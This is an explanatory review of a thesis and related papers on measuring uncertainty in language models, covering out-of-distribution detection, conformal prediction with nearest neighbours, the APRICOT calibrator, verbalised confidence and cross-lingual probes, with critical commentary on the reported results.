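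| Language and task | Original data | Training sizes | OOD test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, intent of a voice command | 15,000 | 15,000 / 12,500 / 10,000 | 1,000 commands outside the known intents |
| Danish, names of people, places and so on | 4,382 | 4,000 / 2,000 / 1,000 | 109 sentences from tweets |
| Finnish, parts of speech | 12,217 | 10,000 / 7,500 / 5,000 | 2,122 sentences from hospital records, forums, tweets and poetry |

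The researchers tested whether the uncertainty scores separate OOD inputs from familiar ones, and whether uncertainty is higher where the model makes larger errors. They measured the first with AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. They measured the second with Kendall's τ, which compares the rankings by uncertainty and by error and runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the rankings agree completely. The table gives results for four of the models at the largest training sizes, with τ calculated over individual tokens.

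| Model | AUROC, English | AUROC, Danish | AUROC, Finnish | τ, Danish news | τ, Danish tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | .88 | .50 | .63 | .50 | .47 |
| LSTM ensemble | .92 | .60 | .67 | .44 | .45 |
| Variational BERT (dropout) | .80 | .86 | .64 | .42 | .17 |
| DDU BERT | .88 | .86 | .61 | .56 | .25 |

Detection worked fairly well in English, where the unfamiliar commands were requests for entirely different things. Every model did poorly in Finnish. These figures somewhat overstate performance, because each is the best result among several uncertainty scores, and no single score was best everywhere.

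Ulmer concludes that pre-trained models and ensembles did best overall. This fits the accuracies in Finnish, where variational and DDU BERT both reached 87 per cent, the ensemble 81 and the plain LSTM 75. But in English, variational BERT got only 45 per cent of the intents right, against 79 for the plain LSTM. A third variant, SNGP BERT, scored .86 at detecting Danish tweets, the same as the other BERT models. It labelled only 22 per cent of the familiar tokens correctly, so a model can evidently detect unfamiliar inputs well while classifying familiar ones badly.

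The Danish result also rests on only 109 sentences. The thesis reports the variation over five training runs, which does not include the variation from which tweets were sampled for the test set. A rough calculation puts this sampling error at 0.02 to 0.03 AUROC. BERT's lead of 0.26 over the ensemble is much too large to be due to sampling error, but smaller differences may be due to it.

The evidence that BERT models are better calibrated is weak. Their ECE values barely differ from those of the LSTMs, and the English values look wrong. DDU BERT has an English ECE of .77 and an accuracy of 79 per cent, yet it put 95 per cent of its probability on an average of only 1.46 classes. It must therefore have been highly confident on most inputs, and a model that is both that confident and that accurate can't have such a large gap between confidence and accuracy. Ulmer and colleagues also reported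 another calibration measure, which the thesis omits. On that measure, DDU BERT did best in English, but a Bayesian LSTM with an accuracy of 27 per cent did best in Finnish.

### More data, worse uncertainty?

Most surprisingly, DDU BERT's uncertainty on the Danish tweets tracked its errors best when the model was trained on the fewest sentences. The other datasets showed similar behaviour to a lesser extent. Ulmer speculates that fine-tuning makes a pre-trained model forget features that would have raised its uncertainty.

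But as the training set grew, the same BERT models became better at separating OOD tweets from familiar text, and worse at indicating which words were likely to be mislabelled. Whether their uncertainty got worse depends on which of these a user needs. Both effects were largest in Danish, where the small test set is another reason for caution.

In Danish and Finnish, uncertainty and error were often negatively correlated over whole sentences, meaning that models tended to be more uncertain about sentences on which they made smaller errors, the opposite of what one would want. Ulmer suspects that a few tokens distort the sentence averages.

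He also examined how uncertainty changes within individual sentences. It was higher on word fragments and fell sharply at punctuation. Mutual information was generally low, so he infers that total uncertainty consists mostly of data uncertainty. This inference is shaky because it comes from a handful of sentences, and because mutual information is also low when the members of an ensemble all make the same mistake. In image recognition, *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) had found that, as theory predicts, model uncertainty rose considerably on inputs far from the training set, while data uncertainty did not.

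### What training throws away

Ulmer's third research question is how a model's inductive biases affect its uncertainty estimates. He concludes that standard architectures and training are not enough to make these estimates reliable. He hypothesizes that this is because a classifier compresses its input and keeps the features that help with its task, so it could discard the features that mark an input as unfamiliar. For example, a model that sorts banking messages may learn to look for "card" and "transfer" and ignore nearly everything else.

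This would explain why adding a density estimator, which measures how common an internal representation is, does not always help. The estimator can only use the features that remain after compression. DDU BERT has such an estimator, but its best detection results came from the ordinary softmax probability. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) also fits the hypothesis. It finds that a training objective that makes the network's representations of same-class examples more similar harms OOD detection.

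The thesis does not test the hypothesis directly, and some work that Ulmer cites elsewhere is evidence against it. Several studies detected OOD inputs from a model's hidden representations, so those representations retain at least some of the relevant information. The failure may lie partly in the final step, where the network reduces them to a few class probabilities. Ulmer suggests looking for signals of uncertainty beyond those probabilities, including in the hidden representations and the input.

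In chapter 7, on open questions, Ulmer raises the more basic difficulty that an estimate of model uncertainty can itself be uncertain. He also acknowledges the criticism of evidential deep learning and mentions credal sets as an alternative. A credal set contains every probability distribution that remains plausible for an input, so complete ignorance corresponds to the set of all distributions. Training neural networks to produce such sets is still difficult. Checking the results is also hard. *Can we trust our models?* argues that there are no principled tools for deciding whether a stated level of model uncertainty is faithful, and proposes a notion of "epistemic calibration" to address this.

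## How can confidence in a language model's output be measured?

The probability of a sentence can understate a language model's confidence in an answer, because the model can word the answer in many ways and the probability is split among them. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.35, "It's Canberra" 0.3, "The capital is Canberra" 0.2 and "Sydney" 0.15. The most probable sentence has a probability of only 0.35, although the three that name Canberra add up to 0.85. Longer sentences also tend to get lower probabilities, because a sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each come to 0.12. Averaging over the tokens removes the effect of length, but the probability is still split among the wordings.

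Kuhn and colleagues (2023) sample several answers, group those that mean the same, and compute the entropy over the groups. This method accounts for paraphrases but requires generating several answers per question. Ulmer instead seeks a statistical guarantee for the choice of each token in chapter 5 of the thesis, and in chapter 6 he trains a small second model to predict whether an answer is right.

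### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It uses a calibration set of held-out examples with known answers. Each example gets a non-conformity score, which is high when the model did badly on it. A simple choice is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. The scores are sorted from smallest to largest, and the threshold is the score at rank (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where N is the number of examples and α is the tolerated error rate.

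Take nine examples with scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.85, and an error rate of 20 per cent. The rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.60. For a new question, the set holds every answer with a probability of at least 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. If the model gives three answers 0.5, 0.42 and 0.08, the set contains the first two. (A formula in the thesis's background chapter instead admits answers with a probability at or above the threshold itself. That does not fit this score, and here it would leave the set empty. Chapter 5 has the correct version.)

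The guarantee assumes that the new example and the nine old ones are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 10, and at eight of those ranks it does not exceed the threshold. The guarantee also holds for a bad model, though the prediction sets are larger.

The 80 per cent coverage is an average over all inputs. A method could cover 95 per cent of easy questions and 65 per cent of hard ones and still meet the guarantee if the two kinds were equally common. Ulmer notes that researchers generally consider a guarantee for each input unachievable with finite data, although they can come closer by calibrating separately within groups.

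### Borrowing from similar contexts

Exchangeability fails for text because each token depends on the ones before it. The likely next words after "Dear Sir or" have little to do with the likely next words at the start of a novel. Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, build on a method by Barber and colleagues (2023) that gives more relevant calibration examples more weight. They run the model over texts whose continuation they know. At every token, they store the non-conformity score and the model's hidden state, the vector from which it computes the next token's probabilities. During generation, they look up the 100 stored states closest to the current state z and give neighbour k the weight

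w_k = exp(−‖z − z_k‖² / τ)

where τ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. They then divide each weight by 1 plus the sum of all the weights. The threshold is the smallest score q such that the neighbours scoring q or less have a total normalised weight of at least 1 − α.

The non-conformity score is the total probability of the correct token and all tokens ranked above it. The method builds a set by adding tokens, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches the threshold. The model then samples its next token from the set.

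The extra 1 in the normalisation is useful when the current state is far from everything in the store, which makes the raw weights small. At an α of 0.1, the normalised weights can only add up to 0.9 if the raw weights add up to at least 9. If they fall short, no threshold qualifies, and the set has to include the whole vocabulary.

Barber and colleagues' bound on coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer, is

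coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ_k w̃_k ε_k

where w̃_k is the normalised weight and ε_k measures how far the distribution behind neighbour k differs from the one behind the current token. For real text ε_k is very hard to estimate, so the bound does not tell a user how much coverage is lost. The weights also depend on the data, which departs from the assumptions of the original proof, as a footnote in the paper acknowledges. The paper's talk of theoretical guarantees therefore seems too strong. The method has a good motivation, but users must check its coverage by experiment.

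Ulmer and colleagues tested their method on translation models of two sizes and two models for open text generation, aiming for 90 per cent coverage. They fed each model the reference text and checked whether the prediction set contained the next reference token. They compared their method with nucleus sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens up to a fixed total probability, and an earlier conformal method by Ravfogel and colleagues (2023), which calibrates within groups of similar entropy. The table shows coverage, with the average set size as a share of the vocabulary in brackets.

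| Task and parameters | Nucleus | Earlier conformal | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English, 400 million | 92% (48%) | >99% (94%) | 83% (17%) |
| German to English, 1.2 billion | 83% (38%) | >99% (99%) | 89% (25%) |
| Japanese to English, 400 million | 93% (54%) | >99% (96%) | 85% (18%) |
| Japanese to English, 1.2 billion | 80% (42%) | >99% (99%) | 89% (30%) |
| Open text, 350 million | 89% (5%) | >99% (90%) | 94% (17%) |
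| Open text, 1.3 billion | 90% (5%) | >99% (88%) | 95% (20%) |

The earlier conformal method reaches its coverage by including almost every token in its sets. In translation, the nearest-neighbour method misses the target by one to seven points, but its sets are much smaller and its coverage is more even. When the researchers grouped the larger German model's predictions by set size, the worst group had 72 per cent coverage with nearest neighbours, compared with 34 per cent with the earlier method and 0 with nucleus sampling. On open text, nucleus sampling comes close to the target with far smaller sets, so the only advantage of nearest neighbours there is more even coverage. The paper suggests offering translators a short list of next words. The nearest-neighbour sets contain 17 per cent of the vocabulary on average, which is thousands of tokens, so this would only work at steps where the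 set is small.

To imitate unfamiliar input, the researchers added random noise to the models' internal vectors. The nearest-neighbour sets grew and coverage stayed near the target, while nucleus sampling's sets stayed the same size and lost coverage in open text generation. Artificial noise is a milder test than a new topic or dialect, though. In German translation, the nearest-neighbour sets tended to be slightly smaller where the model's entropy was higher (a correlation of −0.14, or −0.45 with noise). Ulmer and colleagues take this as evidence that the method uses information beyond the model's own probabilities. The negative correlation also makes set size, which they propose as a measure of uncertainty, harder to interpret.

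Text quality barely changed. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, the smaller German model scored 27.65 with the new method and 27.63 with nucleus sampling. Beam search, which looks for a highly probable whole sentence instead of sampling, scored 28.53. The translation test was very unlikely to show a difference between the sampling methods because its settings put nearly all the probability on the top few tokens. In open-ended text generation, the new method did slightly better with the smaller model and slightly worse with the larger one.

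The paper warns that conformal guarantees could create a false sense of security. One reason it doesn't list is that coverage applies to the next token of a reference text, so every token of a false sentence can come from a valid set. The method also slows generation and needs the model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to their models rarely provide.

### A second model that reads the answers

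Chapter 6 assumes a black-box model, whose text is all that outsiders can see. Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, introduce a method called APRICOT, which works in four steps:

1. Have the language model answer about 12,000 questions and check the answers.
2. Convert each question into a vector that represents its meaning, and group questions with similar vectors.
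3. Calculate the model's accuracy within each group.
4. Train an auxiliary calibrator, here the small language model DeBERTaV3, to predict that accuracy from the text of a question and its answer.

APRICOT groups questions by topic and gives every question in a group the same target confidence, which is the share of the group that the model answered correctly. If the model gets two of three questions about rivers right, all three receive a target of 0.67, including the one it got wrong. The idea comes from the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence. APRICOT uses topics instead because a black-box model provides no confidence scores.

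The groups seem coherent. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, pairs of questions from the same group had an average word-overlap score of 0.39, compared with 0.11 for random pairs. The paper also reports that vectors for questions in the same group are much more similar, but this is weaker evidence because the grouping used such vectors.

The experiments tested Vicuna v1.5, an open model with seven billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA and CoQA, which asks questions about a given passage. Vicuna answered 58 per cent of the TriviaQA questions and 44 per cent of the CoQA questions correctly, while GPT-3.5 answered 85 and 55 per cent correctly. The table gives the ECE, followed by the AUROC for error detection, which is the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one.

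| Method | Vicuna, TriviaQA | Vicuna, CoQA | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | GPT-3.5, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability, adjusted for length | .05 / .79 | .08 / .69 | .04 / .69 | .11 / .70 |
| Verbalised, in words | .02 / .62 | .00 / .48 | .07 / .61 | .07 / .52 |
| Verbalised, in per cent | .38 / .52 | .48 / .53 | .01 / .63 | .25 / .54 |
| Calibrator, right-or-wrong targets | .16 / .81 | .16 / .82 | .14 / .65 | .13 / .81 |
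| Calibrator, group targets | .09 / .83 | .04 / .82 | .06 / .72 | .02 / .81 |

The calibrator is best or joint best at detecting errors in every column. Ulmer and colleagues concede that verbalised uncertainty sometimes has a lower ECE, but they may be conceding too much. Vicuna's ratings in words on CoQA have an ECE of .00 but a Brier score of .45. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and it cannot be far above .25 for a calibrated score, so one of the two figures must be wrong. It is more likely the ECE, since Vicuna's percentages have a similar Brier score of .49 and an ECE of .48. The calibrator with group targets has the lowest Brier score for both models on both datasets, although it leads the next best method by only .01 for GPT-3.5.

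When GPT-3.5 stated its confidence as a percentage, its expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA was .01. This figure is plausible but not very informative, because the model nearly always gave a similar high percentage and the questions were easy for it. On CoQA, similarly uniform high confidence led to an ECE of .25. Vicuna often gave no confidence rating. When asked for one in words, it gave one on only 19 per cent of TriviaQA questions.

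The comparison favours the calibrator because, unlike the raw baselines, it was trained on thousands of graded answers. Platt scaling, which fits two numbers to rescale the sentence probability, also uses graded answers and reached an ECE between .03 and .08. But the rescaled probability ranks the answers in the same order, so Platt scaling cannot improve error detection.

### The model's uncertainty or the question's difficulty?

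To find out what the calibrator learns from, Ulmer and colleagues trained versions on the question alone. These still reached an AUROC of .74 and .70 for Vicuna on the two datasets, and .71 and .72 for GPT-3.5. Adding the answer raised Vicuna's scores to .83 and .82. For GPT-3.5, it helped on CoQA (.82) but hardly on TriviaQA (.72). The text reports a further gain from including the model's step-by-step reasoning, but in the published results Vicuna's scores fell to .80 and .74.

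The group targets partly explain why the question matters so much. Right and wrong answers in the same group have the same target, so an answer's correctness affects its target only through the group average. The calibrator learns which topics this model often gets wrong, and perhaps what its answers on those topics look like.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) show in *Calibration Is Not Enough* that a confidence score can do very well on the usual measures by reflecting only how difficult each question is. They simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each, assigned each question a random difficulty, and made each answer correct with a probability of 1 minus that difficulty. A score that reported this probability and ignored the answers had an ECE of .01 and an AUROC of .83, although it gave right and wrong answers to the same question identical confidence.

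Sensitivity is how much more a method's confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones. Across 11 language models, an auxiliary calibrator similar to APRICOT, trained on right-or-wrong targets, scored only .07 on two question datasets. Asking the model whether its answer is true, and taking the probability of "True", scored .18 and .25. The method with the best overall ranking used the model's hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had generated an answer, so its sensitivity was zero.

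High sensitivity is not always desirable. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital one time and Melbourne the next, both answers should get the same low confidence. But a score with sensitivity near zero can't help choose between candidate answers. Xia and colleagues make a similar point about reranking, where a system generates several answers and keeps the best.

APRICOT's score is thus mostly an estimate of how hard a question is for a given model, with some information from the answer. A developer can use it to decide which questions a person should check, but it doesn't show whether the model has some internal sign of doubt about a particular answer. The developer would also have to retrain the calibrator for a new model. The paper also notes that grouping needs many questions and a good model for comparing them, and that the calibrator may fail on unfamiliar input, as the classifiers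 did. The method also needs answers that someone can mark right or wrong, which is difficult for summaries or translations.

### What a model says about its confidence

Asking a language model for its confidence seems simpler than training a second model to estimate it. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two tasks that this can involve. The model may only put into words an estimate that another method produced, or it may also have to produce the estimate. The poor results above concern the second task, so a calibrator could supply the estimate and the language model could word it.

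Stated confidence can be hard to interpret. People use and understand "possible" for probabilities from 17 to 89 per cent, and they read it as more likely when it refers to deafness than to insomnia, even if both are equally common. Percentages are less exact than they look because speakers round them. The paper argues that models should imitate human ways of expressing uncertainty to some degree, and criticises the field for relying mostly on prompts that ask for numbers. In its tests of five commercial models, calibration errors reached 44 per cent, and the models' use of strengthening and weakening phrases ranged from matching their accuracy perfectly to contradicting it.

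The paper's survey shows that people also hedge to be polite, to avoid blame, or because they are speaking to a superior. A model that imitated all of this would hedge more naturally, but its hedges would be a less reliable sign of whether the answer is right.

More recent results on stated confidence are no better. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark study, reports that models trained to follow instructions mostly gave one of a few high confidence scores when answering long-form scientific questions, and that these scores did not correlate with accuracy.

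### Looking inside the model, across languages

Developers with access to a model's hidden states can also use them to estimate confidence. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a linear probe, a very simple model that turns a weighted average of the hidden states from all layers into a probability that the answer is correct. They trained it only on French questions and answers, then tested it on five other languages. For the open model Qwen3 8B on one of their two datasets, AUROC was .82 in French and Spanish, .80 in Russian, .73 in Polish, .70 in English and .64 in Japanese.

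The model therefore seems to encode something about correctness in a form shared across several languages. Removing the middle layers reduced the probe's performance most, which fits earlier evidence that those layers are the least language-specific. When the probe used the state at the end of the question instead of the end of the answer, AUROC in French fell from .82 to .73. This drop is about as large as APRICOT's on Vicuna's trivia answers, although the models and questions differ.

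Calibration depended more on whether the model was about as accurate in a language as in French than on how similar the two languages are. A probe trained where 18 per cent of answers are right will predict a similar rate elsewhere. Verbalised confidence had the worst calibration of the methods that Kyriakou and colleagues compared. On the same dataset in Japanese, its ECE was .72, against .16 for the probe. Sentence probability separated right from wrong Japanese answers much better than the probe did, with an AUROC of .81.

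These 2026 studies do not establish how well the strongest current models are calibrated. Kyriakou and colleagues used two open models with eight billion parameters, and Xia and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now old.

### Ulmer's answer and what he leaves open

Ulmer's fourth research question is how to meet the special difficulties of language. He answers that nearest neighbours are a well-motivated way to handle the dependence between tokens, and that an auxiliary calibrator can provide confidence scores even for closed models. He reports similar general trends across languages in all his experiments, but no single best method for classifiers. He expects confidence estimates based on text alone to have limits, and suggests ordering methods by the access they need, from hidden states to token probabilities to text.

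Ulmer sees conformal prediction as particularly promising because it works with any underlying model. An extension called conformal risk control can bound quantities other than coverage, and he suggests applying it to toxicity or truthfulness. This would still require a reliable way to measure those properties.

These methods are hard to check because nobody knows the true uncertainty of a prediction. Researchers rely on substitutes such as calibration and error detection, but Ulmer warns that a method can do well on one of them for bad reasons. One of his BERT classifiers had a high correlation between uncertainty and error over whole sentences only because its training had failed. He suggests collecting several human answers to the same question, so that researchers can compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's.

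Most methods also score single tokens or single answers, but a user may want to know how far to trust a paragraph or a long conversation. Ulmer considers how to combine uncertainty across these levels an open question. Even perfect scores for each sentence would not be enough, because errors can depend on each other. If a model makes ten statements that are each 90 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 35 per cent if their errors are independent, but 90 per cent if they all depend on the same fact.
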